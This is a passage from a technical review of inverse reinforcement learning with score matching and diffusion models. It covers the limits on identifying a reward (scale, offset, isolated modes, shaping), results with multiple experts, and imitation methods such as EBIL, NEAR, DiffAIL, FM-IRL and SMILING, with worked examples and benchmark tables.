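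Both remedies remove inconsistency but not other errors. If a scalar network in the first example learned −8(a − 2) instead of −8(a − 1), the preferences it implies would be transitive but centred on the wrong movement.

### Three densities, three meanings

The identity applies to the density of actions in a given state. Diffusion models can also learn the density of visited states or of whole trajectories, and the scores of these densities mean different things.

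| Density | Logarithm for a soft-optimal expert | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in a given state | Soft advantage divided by α | Which nearby actions are better |
| Visited states | No fixed relation to reward or value | Which nearby states the expert visits more often |
| Whole trajectories | Total return divided by α, plus the log-density of a baseline and a constant, if the environment is deterministic | Which changes would raise the return, once the baseline's score has been subtracted |

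States that an expert visits often need not be good ones. In the three-place example from the discussion of AIRL, the expert moves from S to A (+1) or B (−1) and back. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, a soft-optimal expert chooses A 86% of the time, so half of all visits are to S, 43% are to A and 7% are to B. A reward equal to the log-density of states would rank S highest because every route passes through it. It would still rank A above B, so it contains some information about the expert's aims as well as about the layout.

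The log-density of a joint model of states and actions is the log-density of the state plus the log-probability of the action given that state. Its gradient with respect to the action is therefore the ordinary score, but its gradient with respect to the state also depends on how often the expert visits each state.

For whole trajectories, Nuti and colleagues compare an expert model with a baseline model of undirected behaviour. They assume that the density of the expert's trajectories is proportional to the baseline's density times the exponential of the return. Subtracting the baseline's score from the expert's then leaves the gradient of the return. The baseline is necessary because the laws of motion alone can make a trajectory common. The return is a total for the whole trajectory, and they divide it into steps by requiring it to be the average of one network's outputs for each state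 and action.

This calculation can go wrong when chance affects the return. Suppose that every episode ends with a coin flip that gives a reward of 10 for heads and 0 for tails, whatever the agent has done. The expert and the baseline get heads equally often, so the ratio of their densities is the same for both outcomes, and the inferred difference in return is 0 instead of 10. In general, the logarithm of the ratio is the sum of the soft advantages along the trajectory, divided by α, with V defined relative to the baseline. In a deterministic environment with no discounting, that sum equals the return minus the value of the starting state. In a random environment, the sum also leaves out the effects of luck, so it is a reasonable measure of what the expert chose but does not give the return.

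### Gradients with respect to a policy's parameters

An older form of IRL also uses gradients, but takes them with respect to the policy's parameters θ, such as the weights of a network. (Statisticians also use "score" for the gradient of log π with respect to θ.) If the expert's policy is optimal, no small change in θ can raise its expected return, so the gradient of the return is zero. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, Pirotta and Restelli (2016) look for the reward that brings this gradient closest to zero.

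Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of progress and energy saved, and θ is the arm's speed. If a slight increase in speed changes expected progress at a rate of 2 and energy saved at a rate of −6, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 make the two effects cancel. Weights of zero would also give a zero gradient, so Pirotta and Restelli require non-negative weights that add up to one. Even with this requirement, redundant features can leave many solutions. *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (2023) states that a zero gradient is necessary but not sufficient for optimality. For this reason, *On the use of the policy gradient and Hessian* (Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, 2020) adds a criterion based on second derivatives.

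A learner who is still improving reveals more. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that each update Δₜ of the parameters equals a step size ηₜ times the gradient of the return. That gradient is Gₜω, where ω contains the reward weights and the columns of Gₜ are the gradients of the features' expected totals. Least squares then gives the weights directly:

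ω = (Σ ηₜ² GₜᵀGₜ)⁻¹ Σ ηₜ GₜᵀΔₜ

The solution is unique if the matrix in brackets is invertible. If the step sizes are known, it also determines the scale of the reward, because doubling the reward would double every update. An observer usually sees only trajectories, so Ramponi and colleagues also give a version that first estimates the parameters by behaviour cloning, then alternates between estimating step sizes and weights. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the weighted features with a neural network but assumes a known step size.

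## Mathematical results: rewards that the score cannot tell apart

More than one reward can fit the score (the gradient of the log-density), even when the score is known exactly. Some of the information needed to tell these rewards apart never showed in the expert's behaviour, so no method can recover it from the recordings. Other information is in the recordings but is lost when a method keeps only the score.

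### Scale

The score determines only the ratio Q/α. An expert who cares twice as much about precision but has twice the temperature moves the gripper in exactly the same way.

If the temperature is the same in every state, a wrong guess at it multiplies the whole inferred reward by a constant, and the same policies remain best. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to counting in dollars or in cents. The constant matters once the inferred reward is added to another one. If an engineer adds a penalty of 1 for each collision, whether the robot risks a collision to save time depends on the guessed temperature, which the engineer can't check from the demonstrations. A similar problem arises when pooling demonstrations from several experts. If a steady surgeon and a clumsy one want the same things equally, assuming the same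 temperature for both will make the steady one appear to want them more.

### The offset

Adding any function c(s) of the state to Q also leaves the score unchanged. Ji and colleagues conclude that a learned energy with an exact score ranks the actions within a state correctly, but that the difference in energy between two states includes an arbitrary term, c(s) − c(s′). A lower energy in one state than in another therefore does not show that the first state is better.

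The offset is harmless if a robot only has to pick the best action in its current state, but it can do a lot of harm when a new agent treats the energy as a reward and adds it up over time. Suppose an expert in a room can leave, which ends the episode, or stay for another step. The expert leaves with probability 0.9 and stays with probability 0.1, and we set γ = 0.9 and α = 1. (Two discrete actions have no score, but the arithmetic of the offset is the same.) The table compares three rewards for a new agent.

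| Reward | For leaving | For each step of staying | Total for leaving at once | Total for staying forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.11 | −23.03 |
| Log-probabilities, with 3 added to both | 2.89 | 0.70 | 2.89 | 6.97 |
| Log-probabilities, with 3 added to leaving and 0.3 to staying | 2.89 | −2.00 | 2.89 | −20.03 |

In the second row, the two actions differ by the same amount as in the first, but staying forever is now the better plan because the agent collects the extra 3 at every step until it leaves. Any offset above about 2.55 has this effect. With an offset of 3, even an agent with the expert's own entropy bonus would stay 98.5% of the time, instead of 10%.

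The third row is harmless because it is potential-based shaping. Giving the room a potential Φ and the outside a potential of zero adds −Φ to the reward for leaving and 0.9Φ − Φ to the reward for staying. With Φ = −3, these amounts are 3 and 0.3. No potential adds the same non-zero amount to both actions, so the offset in the second row isn't shaping. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that an offset depending only on the state usually lacks the shaping form and may change the best policy.

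The log-probabilities are a safe reward in any task, as long as the environment stays the same. Combining the soft-optimal policy with the Bellman equation gives

log π(a|s) = (r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] − V(s)) / α

This is the true reward, shaped by the potential V and divided by the temperature α. The shaping terms cancel except at the start, so the expected total for any policy is (true return − V(s₀))/α. The ranking of policies therefore does not change.

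Converting an energy E into a log-probability requires integrating exp(−E) over all actions in each state. This is easy when the action is one sideways movement, but hard when a diffusion policy outputs a sequence of movements for many joints. Algorithms that use an energy as a reward therefore choose the offset in ways that need less computation.

### Islands

The unknown offset is a single constant in each state only if the score estimate is good everywhere between the actions under comparison. To widen the gap in the obstacle example, let the two groups of actions be Gaussians centred on −5 and 5, with standard deviation 1 and weights 0.9 and 0.1. The best action on the left is worth α ln 9, or about 2.2α, more than the best one on the right. The score is

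score(a) = −a − 5 + 10 · w(a), with w(a) = 1 / (1 + 9 · exp(−10a))

where w(a) is the probability that an action at a belongs to the right-hand group. Near −5, w is almost 0 and the score is that of the left-hand Gaussian alone. Near 5, w is almost 1 and the score is that of the right-hand Gaussian. The weights enter only through the 9, which determines where the score jumps from one formula to the other. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 the jump is at 0.22, while with equal weights it is at 0. The jump has a height of 10, so moving it by 0.22 changes the integral of the score by 2.2, which is ln 9.

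Only about one action in 30,000 falls within 1 cm of the middle. Averaged over the expert's actions, the squared difference between this score and the equal-weights score is about 0.00001, while the square of this score is about 1. Learning the wrong weights therefore barely increases a network's training loss.

*Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) described score matching as "completely blind" to the relative mass of components that don't touch. Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, proved that if two mixtures of the same two Gaussians differ only in their weights, the average squared difference between their scores goes to zero as the Gaussians move apart. Zhang, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching*, proved that two densities with the same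 score must be equal if they cover one connected region, but need not be if the region is in separate pieces. A soft-optimal expert with finite Q gives every possible action some probability, so the gap between the Gaussians is never completely empty and unlimited data would reveal the weights. If a mechanical stop made the middle actions impossible, no amount of data would reveal the weights through the score.

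Training noise restores some of the information. Noise with σ = 3 widens each Gaussian to a variance of 10, so the two overlap. The switch from one formula to the other becomes gradual, and its centre is at 2.2 for weights of 0.9 and 0.1, compared with 0 for equal weights. The average squared difference between the scores for these two sets of weights is about a quarter of the average squared score, which is large enough for a network to learn easily. With σ = 30, the noise blurs the two groups together and this ratio drops below 2%. Most of the information about the weights is therefore at intermediate noise levels.

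In *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) prove that, for two Gaussians of equal width and a standard noise schedule, a small total score error across all noise levels guarantees that the generated samples have nearly the right weights, in any number of dimensions. They also trained diffusion models on a compressed representation of handwritten ones and eights, with 40% ones. Samples from an ordinary diffusion model had this proportion right to within 1%. When they changed the noise schedule so that the loss was ten times less sensitive to the proportion, the error rose to 31%, although the digits looked just as good. They warn that samplers with few denoising steps, which robots often use for speed, may get such proportions wrong without any visible sign.

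The theorem assumes that the positions of the two groups are known. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) notes that earlier work had not covered estimating positions and weights jointly, particularly when the positions depend on an input. An expert's two habits depend on the state in the same way.

A diffusion policy can thus go left nine times out of ten even though the right-hand route ranks first by its energy. Sampling starts at high noise, where the score sends the correct share of samples to each side, and the low-noise steps only refine those samples. But in Ji and colleagues' algorithm, the energy returned with each action is the one for the lowest noise level, where the relative height of the two groups has almost no effect on the loss. Because one network covers all the levels, the correct proportions may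 carry over from the higher ones, but the training does not ensure this. Zhang, Barber and colleagues found that in energy models trained with gradually decreasing noise, the blindness returned as the noise approached zero.

A second training task can repair this. In *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026) train the energy both to denoise and to identify which noise level a sample came from. The correct answer to the second task depends on the ratios between the densities at different noise levels, not on their slopes. At high noise, the score determines the relative heights of the two groups, and the ratios carry this information to the low-noise energy. They prove that only the true densities minimise the two losses together. The method again uses a classifier, but it is not adversarial, because its training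 samples don't depend on a changing learner. They tested it on known Gaussian mixtures, combinations of models and sampling problems from physics, but not on demonstrated behaviour.

Another option is to count how often the policy goes each way, but this requires many samples in every state and a rule for dividing them into groups. Any error in the sampler's proportions also carries over into the counts.

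### What an exact policy leaves open

Suppose that someone has solved the problems of offset and islands and knows log π exactly, for every state and action. Many rewards still remain. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes π soft-optimal and v its soft value:

r(s, a) = α · log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

Setting v = 0 everywhere gives the log-policy itself as the reward. The theorem covers finite numbers of states and actions, and counting shows why exactly one number per state is left free. With 100 states and 5 actions, a reward consists of 500 numbers. The policy provides only 400 independent probabilities, because they add up to one in each state, and the remaining 100 numbers are the values of the states.

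These rewards all produce the same behaviour in the expert's environment, but they can disagree once the environment changes. Suppose the exit from the room is a turnstile that charges 5.1, giving a reward of −5.1, and each step of waiting gives a reward of −2.8. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, a soft-optimal expert leaves with probability 0.9, as before. If the turnstile then jams, so that it takes the money but doesn't open, the best policy is to wait forever, for a discounted return of −28. An agent trained on the log-probabilities receives −0.11 for using the turnstile and −2.30 for waiting, so it keeps paying at the turnstile, for a discounted return of −51 under the original reward.

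The mistake arises because the log-policy includes the value of what used to happen next. When the dynamics or the discount factor change, α log π differs from a properly shaped version of the true reward by

γ_old · E_old[V(s′)] − γ_new · E_new[V(s′)]

V is 0 outside the turnstile and −5 in the room. In the old environment the turnstile led outside, but in the new one the agent stays in the room after paying, so the log-policy overrates each payment by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A change in patience causes the same kind of error. If the turnstile works but the new agent has γ = 0.4, the penalty for waiting forever is only 4.7, which is less than the toll, yet the log-policy still favours leaving.

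Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine exactly which rewards are consistent with a soft-optimal policy when the reward may also depend on the next state. Two rewards give the same policy if and only if they differ by potential-based shaping and a redistribution of reward over possible next states that leaves every expected reward unchanged. For example, if a push topples a block half the time, a reward of 1 for toppling it has the same effect as a reward of 0.5 for every push.

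They consider this ambiguity harmless as long as the new agent works in the same environment with the same discount factor, because all rewards in the class then rank all policies identically. They prove that there is no guarantee at all for any other environment. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank policies identically. If the transition probabilities change in even one state, the class contains rewards at distance 1 from each other. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless the agent's actions don't affect the next state.

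A tiny change can have a large effect. In the block example, a reward of 1,000.5 for toppling the block and −999.5 for failing also averages 0.5, but if a better tool raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%, the average becomes 20.5. Shaping is sensitive to small changes too. When γ falls from 0.9 to 0.89, a shaping term leaves an extra reward of 0.01 · Φ(s′), which is large if Φ is.

These are worst cases over all rewards that fit the behaviour, and they depend on such huge terms. The log-policy is one reward in the class, and its error is the difference between the two expectations of V given above. If the values are moderate and the change is small, the error at each step is also small. The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee of transfer, but they do not imply that an inferred reward will fail in every slightly different environment.

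### Several experts with one reward

A second expert can supply the missing values. Suppose that another person faces the same toll and the same cost of waiting but is less patient, with γ = 0.5. This expert leaves with probability 0.47. Let V₁ and V₂ be the values of the room for the two experts. Both must imply the same reward for each action:

- For leaving: log 0.90 + V₁ = log 0.47 + V₂
- For waiting: log 0.10 + 0.1 · V₁ = log 0.53 + 0.5 · V₂

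The solution is V₁ = −5.0 and V₂ = −4.3, and putting either value back into the equations gives the toll of 5.1 and the waiting cost of 2.8. (In this example the reward is fixed completely, because both experts are known to earn nothing after leaving.)

Cao and colleagues prove the general version for two soft-optimal experts with the same reward and temperature but different discount factors or transition probabilities. The experts' behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if the two problems are "value-distinguishing", meaning that no shaping term in the first problem equals a shaping term in the second unless at least one of the two potentials is constant. If the equations have no solution, no single reward fits both experts, so an assumption was wrong.

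Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace this condition with one that a computer can check. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where T₁ and T₂ contain the two experts' transition probabilities for that action. They then stack the results for all actions. The reward can be recovered up to a constant if and only if the rank of the stacked matrix is one less than twice the number of states. In 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. The condition also held in a 100-cell grid where the two experts' movements were disturbed with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2 respectively, and when the experts differed only in their discount factors.

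Different discount factors are not always enough. In the three-place example, the agent visits S at every second step whatever it does, so a bonus for being in S cannot be detected at any discount factor. Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors in one environment are enough exactly when a single expert would be enough for a reward known to depend only on the state. Cao and colleagues find that two discount factors are always enough for linear systems with continuous actions, quadratic rewards and Gaussian noise.

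The experts must also differ considerably. In the turnstile example, recovering V₁ requires dividing by the difference between the discount factors, which is 0.4, so an error of 0.01 in the estimated log-probability of waiting shifts V₁ by about 0.025. If the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.89, the same error would shift V₁ by about 1. A small error in the transition probabilities can also change the rank of a matrix. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test for estimated probabilities, which requires a certain eigenvalue to exceed a multiple of the estimation error.

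Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward cannot be recovered from any number of experts if part of the state develops independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. The weather and stock prices are usually modelled this way. An expert may love sunny days, but nothing they do brings more of them, so the preference never shows in their choices.

A preference that affects no choice may not matter to the new agent either. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward that fits the observed experts works in a new environment if and only if observing another expert there would rule out none of the remaining rewards. They tested this in a grid where a changing wind pushed the agent. The reward never became fully recoverable, but after four experts with different winds, a fifth ruled out no more rewards. A reward fitted to those four produced the best policy under a new wind. In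 a model of a company's investments, two experts were too few to identify the reward, since the rank was 552 rather than the required 799, but their data were enough to predict behaviour in a third, much more volatile market. When the researchers also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, they could recover the weights exactly.

Far fewer environments may be necessary if the observer can choose them. Amin and Singh show that an observer who can impose any transition probabilities needs only a logarithmic number, although they assume a perfectly optimal expert and a reward that depends only on the state. Robot demonstrations usually come from one environment, and nobody knows a human demonstrator's discount factor. Changing the load or friction between demonstrations is a more realistic way to obtain the second environment.

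### Limits of the data and limits of the score

Skalse and Abate's theorems depend only on the assumed relation between reward and behaviour, so they also apply to adversarial methods. Even a perfectly trained AIRL classifier cannot determine the temperature, and its unrestricted reward is the same log-policy that makes the agent return to the jammed turnstile. A score-based method can also use the assumption behind AIRL's successes with transfer, that reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues give a system of linear equations in the state values that has a solution exactly when some state-only reward explains a given policy.

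Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can produce a definite but wrong answer. Under this assumption, the first expert's behaviour at the turnstile implies a penalty of 2.55 for every step in the room, whichever action they take. The second expert's behaviour implies a penalty of about 0.5. We can tell that the true reward depends on the action only because these two estimates disagree.

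The arbitrary offset and the island constants, by contrast, arise only with the score. AIRL's f has the correct offset at the ideal end point. Until then, f is distorted in favour of states the learner visits too rarely, and this distortion also acts as an offset.

A classifier also works when the actions form separate islands. If the expert goes left nine times out of ten and the learner half the time, the ideal classifier gives a probability of 0.64 that a left action came from the expert and 0.17 that a right action did. It can learn these probabilities from common actions, without any examples from the gap between the islands. On these two points, a well-trained adversarial method has the advantage over a raw energy. The advantage comes from comparing densities directly, not from adversarial training, and maximum-likelihood IRL with a normalised policy has it without an adversary.

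## Imitation experiments: rewards built from the density of visited states

The log-density of the states an expert visits has no fixed relation to reward or value, but it is high where a learner's behaviour resembles the expert's. Several groups have therefore used it, or a quantity derived from it, as a reward for training learners, and judged the result by how well the learner behaves. Most of these methods can work from recorded states alone. This helps with motion-capture recordings of a dancer, for example, because they don't include the dancer's muscle commands.

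### Energies learned in advance

In *Energy-Based Imitation Learning*, Liu, He and colleagues (2021) finish learning the reward before they train the learner. Their method, EBIL, adds Gaussian noise of one fixed size to the expert's state-action pairs and trains an energy network by denoising score matching. It then freezes the network and trains a learner by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the linearly rescaled negative energy as the reward.

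Liu and colleagues tested EBIL on several simulated bodies, using four demonstrated trajectories per task. The demonstrations came from mediocre experts in one test and strong experts in another. The table shows some of the results, where higher is better.

| Task and expert | EBIL | GAIL | AIRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, mediocre expert | 2,335 | 329 | 216 | 2,637 |
| Hopper, mediocre expert | 1,041 | 1,673 | 127 | 1,407 |
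| Humanoid, mediocre expert | 472 | 300 | 287 | 1,515 |
| Walker, strong expert | 3,027 | 4,093 | 3,987 | 4,807 |
| Hopper, strong expert | 2,402 | 3,118 | 3,399 | 3,286 |
| Lunar lander, strong expert | 238 | −86 | −66 | 255 |

EBIL did better than both adversarial methods on the walker and the humanoid with mediocre experts, but much worse than them on the walker and the hopper with strong experts. The first test also scored the policy at the end of training, which penalises a method whose performance fluctuates, while the second scored the best checkpoint, which hides fluctuations. Part of EBIL's advantage in the first test may therefore have come from steadier training, and saving checkpoints can partly make up for a lack of steadiness.

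An energy learned with little noise is informative only near the demonstrations, and a beginner's movements are nowhere near them. Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, therefore train one energy network for a range of noise levels. The data are pairs of successive body positions from motion capture, and a higher output means a closer resemblance to the expert. After this training, the network stays fixed and a simulated humanoid learns by PPO:

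1. The humanoid starts with the reward for the highest noise level, which blurs the expert's movements so widely that even clumsy attempts get some guidance.
2. The algorithm compares the average reward of recent movements with the average just after the last change of level.
3. If the reward has risen by more than a set fraction, the algorithm moves to the next lower noise level. If it has fallen by more than that fraction, the algorithm goes back to the level above.

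Diwan and colleagues compared NEAR with Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), which trains a classifier on the same kind of data. They ran each method five times per motion and measured how far the learner's poses were from the expert's.

| Motion | Recorded clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
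| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

NEAR matched AMP when there were many clips and did worse when there was only one. On four of the six motions, its measured smoothness was closer to the expert's than AMP's was.

Changing the noise level made less difference than the design suggests. With one fixed level, the pose error was 0.49 for walking and 0.62 for running, about the same as with the full procedure. For the crane pose, the error was 0.94 with the full procedure and 1.38 with a fixed level, although the fixed-level runs varied a great deal. The form of the network may explain the small effect. Diwan and colleagues compute a single energy for each movement and divide it by the noise level σ, so the rewards at two levels differ only by a constant factor. A squashing function applied afterwards makes that factor matter somewhat, but the reward does not change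 from blurred to sharp in the way the explanation of the method implies.

### The missing entropy

Both methods reward the learner for being where the expert often was. That is not the same as visiting each state as often as the expert did. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log d_π(s) − log d_E(s) over the learner's visits, where d_π and d_E are the visitation densities of learner and expert. It is zero only when the two densities are equal. Reversing the sign gives

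−KL = E[log d_E(s)] + H(d_π)

where the average is over the learner's visits and H(d_π) is their entropy, which is larger the more widely the learner spreads its time. A fixed density supplies only the first term.

Suppose an expert robot spends 70% of its time at a workbench and 30% at a shelf, and a learner could stay at either place for any length of time.

| Learner | Average log-density | Entropy of its visits | Sum |
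|---|---|---|---|
| Divides its time as the expert does | −0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Never leaves the workbench | −0.36 | 0 | −0.36 |

When policies are scored by log-density alone, never leaving the workbench scores higher than exact imitation. This would be true even if the density were estimated perfectly, so a better network would not help. Exact imitation scores higher once the entropy is included.

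Liu and colleagues take the same divergence over state-action pairs and replace it with an upper bound. The bound keeps the entropy of the learner's choice of action, which standard maximum-entropy algorithms supply, but drops the entropy of the states the learner visits. In the three-place example, the expert goes from S to A (+1) 86% of the time and to B (−1) otherwise, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1. If the reward is the expert's log-density of state-action pairs, action a has an advantage of 1.8 because the expert chose it more often, and a further 0.9 × 1.8 because it leads to the more frequently visited place. The expert's preference therefore counts twice, and a soft-optimal learner goes to A 97% of the time.

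Several observations fit this account. In EBIL's simplest test, on a one-dimensional track, the learner's average move was close to the expert's, but its moves varied less. In another test, a point that had to follow a path drawn on a plane went back and forth near the start, and Liu and colleagues had to add a bonus for exploring along one axis. Diwan and colleagues also report that learners get stuck when the recordings contain the same movement in both directions. A learner can repeat such a movement forwards and backwards and stay in states like those in the recordings, so the log-density does not fall.

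Liu and colleagues also found that the learner sometimes did better with a half-trained energy network than with a fully trained one, so a more accurate density can be a less useful reward. They explain that a fully trained energy gives almost no guidance away from the demonstrations, while a half-trained one slopes more gently. This problem is separate from the missing entropy, and NEAR's wide noise levels address it.

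### Exploiting a frozen model

Reinforcement learning searches for high rewards wherever they occur, including where a network's output is wrong. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* that a learner can exploit a frozen diffusion model by finding states that the model denoises well even though they look nothing like the expert's.

"Diffusion Imitation from Observation" tests a variant of its method, DIFO, that uses a frozen model. The variant trains a diffusion model to predict the expert's next state from the current one, freezes it, and rewards the learner when the model can denoise the learner's latest transition. It learned poorly in most of the eight tasks, which included mazes, robot arms and a racing game played from images, and did well only at closing a drawer. Removing the part of DIFO's training that uses the learner's own data made learning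 fail in both tasks examined, a maze and a walking task.

Errors far from the demonstrations and the missing entropy may both contribute to these failures. Another possible cause is that a model of the next state given the current one does not measure whether the expert would have been in the current state. The experiments do not separate these explanations, but each would be a reason to train the signal on the learner's behaviour as well.

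### Diffusion models as classifiers

A diffusion model's denoising error can stand in for a log-density. Suppose the expert's gripper positions average 3 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and training adds noise with σ = 1 cm. For a position x, the ideal network's average squared error in predicting the noise is

0.25 + (x − 3)²/4

The error is 0.25 at 3 cm, 1.25 at 5 cm and 2.5 at 6 cm. Like the negative log-density, it grows with the square of the distance from the mean. Computing it takes one or a few evaluations of the network, whereas generating a sample requires running the whole denoising procedure.

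*DiffAIL* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) builds GAIL's classifier from this denoising error. The classifier estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert as D = exp(−error), and the learner's reward is −log(1 − D), averaged over the noise levels. Training lowers the error on the expert's pairs and raises it on the learner's, so the network no longer learns the expert's score.

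Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning (DRAIL), from 2024, gives the network a label as an additional input, which marks the data as the expert's or the learner's. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) describes how it uses a single denoising step to compute the error under each label and feeds the difference into a sigmoid to get D. DIFO uses the same construction for pairs of successive states. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *FM-IRL*, replace the diffusion model with flow matching, a related technique in which the network learns the velocity that carries noise to data. They use AIRL's form of reward, which makes the formula especially simple:

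r = log D − log(1 − D) = L_learner − L_expert

where L_learner and L_expert are the network's errors under the two labels. The reward is high for behaviour that the network handles well as the expert's and badly as the learner's.

If each error approximates a negative log-density, the reward approximates log d_E − log d_π. The second term, which a frozen density leaves out, lowers the reward wherever the learner already spends much of its time, so the learner no longer gains reward by staying at the workbench. Suppose the learner's gripper positions average 6 cm, with the same standard deviation as the expert's. With ideal denoisers for both, the difference in error gives a reward of 2.25 at 3 cm and −2.25 at 6 cm. Once the learner's average has moved to 3 cm, the two errors are equal and the reward is zero everywhere.

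These classifiers have produced strong imitators. With one demonstrated trajectory per task, Wang and colleagues compared the best scores reached during training:

| Method | Hopper | Cheetah | Ant | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAIL | 3,382 | 5,362 | 5,143 | 6,292 |
| GAIL | 2,916 | 4,383 | 4,530 | 1,943 |
| Behaviour cloning | 2,376 | 2,782 | 2,942 | 1,091 |
| Expert | 3,402 | 4,463 | 4,228 | 6,717 |

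Huang and colleagues report that DIFO matched or beat the best competing method on all eight of their tasks. The competitors included versions of GAIL, AIRL and IQ-Learn that learn from states alone. FM-IRL had the best final performance on five of six tasks, ahead of GAIL, AIRL, DRAIL and behaviour cloning with a diffusion policy. FM-IRL also pulls the learner's actions towards ones that the flow model generates, so the reward may not be the only reason for its success.

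FM-IRL's results also depended on how good the expert was. On the walker, when the expert's return was 5,357, FM-IRL reached 4,287 and the diffusion policy 2,091. When the expert's return was only 265, FM-IRL reached 99 and the diffusion policy 247. Wan and colleagues suggest that such poor demonstrations did not contain enough information to infer a meaningful reward.

All these methods remain adversarial. Wang and colleagues call the training of DiffAIL's diffusion loss "an adversarial process", and Wan and colleagues place their reward model within adversarial imitation learning. A diffusion network may make a better classifier, but the reward still changes with the learner and fades as the learner improves.

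### SMILING: a second score network

Wu and colleagues keep a signal that follows the learner but train it entirely by regression. Their method, SMILING, fits one score network to the expert's states and another to the learner's. It measures the mismatch by adding noise to both sets of states and comparing the scores:

D(d_π, d_E) = E ‖∇ log d_π,t(s_t) − ∇ log d_E,t(s_t)‖²

Here t sets the noise level. Multiplying the state s by exp(−t) and adding Gaussian noise of variance 1 − exp(−2t) gives s_t. Densities with subscript t describe these noised states. The average is over the learner's states, the noise and all values of t from 0 to some maximum T.

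In the gripper example, the expert's positions are centred on 3 cm and the learner's on 6 cm. Both densities keep a variance of 1 at every noise level, but their means move closer together as the states shrink. The scores differ by 3 exp(−t) everywhere, so the squared difference is 9 exp(−2t), which is 9 without noise and about 1.22 at t = 1.

#### The variance correction

The learner's score is unknown. One option is to fit a network to it and insert the result in the formula, but Wu and colleagues show that this can cause a large error, because any mistake in the network is multiplied by the gap between the two scores, which has no upper limit.

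The other is to use the denoising target from ordinary score matching, ν, whose average for a given s_t is the learner's score. But a squared difference depends on the spread of ν as well as its average:

E‖g_E − ν‖² = E‖g_E − ∇ log d_π,t‖² + E‖∇ log d_π,t − ν‖²

where g_E is the expert's score network. The first term on the right is the mismatch we want. The second is the variance of the target, which changes with the learner's policy, so ignoring it would distort the comparison between policies.

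SMILING estimates the variance by fitting a second network, g_L, to the same targets. The smallest squared error that any network can achieve on the learner's states is that variance, so subtracting it from the expert network's error leaves the mismatch. In the gripper example at t = 1, the expert's network has an average squared error of 1.375 on the learner's states, and g_L has 0.157. The difference is 1.218, which agrees with 9 exp(−2).

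The correction also restores the entropy term that EBIL and NEAR lack. Summed over the noise levels, the error of the expert's network equals the negative average of the expert's log-density at the learner's states, plus a constant. Summed the same way, the error of the learner's network equals the entropy of the learner's state visits, plus the same constant. Without the correction, SMILING would train the learner on a fixed density.

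#### The cost and the loop

Splitting the corrected mismatch into contributions from individual states gives the cost that the learner tries to minimise:

c(s) = E[‖g_E(s_t, t) − ν‖² − ‖g_L(s_t, t) − ν‖²]

A state is expensive if the expert's network denoises it badly and the learner's network denoises it well. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Fit g_E to the expert's recorded states and freeze it.
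2. Collect states visited by the learner and fit g_L to the states from all its policies so far.
3. Compute the cost from the two networks.
4. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on that cost, then return to step 2.

Using states from all earlier policies makes g_L change more slowly than if each round used only the latest policy. Wu and colleagues prove that the learner approaches the expert's performance as the two regressions and the policy search become more accurate.

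SMILING's cost is one denoising error minus another, the same structure as the reward in FM-IRL with the sign reversed. The training differs in that each of SMILING's networks learns only to denoise its own data as well as possible, not to denoise the other network's data badly.

With exact scores, the divergence Wu and colleagues use equals the KL divergence when summed over all noise levels, although they present it as a departure from the measures that classifiers estimate. For the gripper densities, the KL divergence and the integral of 9 exp(−2t) over all t are both 4.5. The two are equal in general because, under this noise process, the KL divergence falls at a rate equal to the average squared difference between the scores. By the same calculation, summing the cost of a state over the noise levels gives log d_π(s) − log d_E(s) if T is large, with d_π averaged over the learner's policies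 so far. The ideal classifier in AIRL returns the negative of this quantity, but for state-action pairs and the current policy, so SMILING estimates a similar reward in a different way.

#### Still a game

Wu and colleagues contrast SMILING with adversarial methods, but also write its objective as a "two-player zero sum game". The policy is trained to minimise the corrected mismatch, while the learner's score network is trained to maximise it by denoising the learner's states as well as possible. The cost therefore changes with the learner, as in GAIL.

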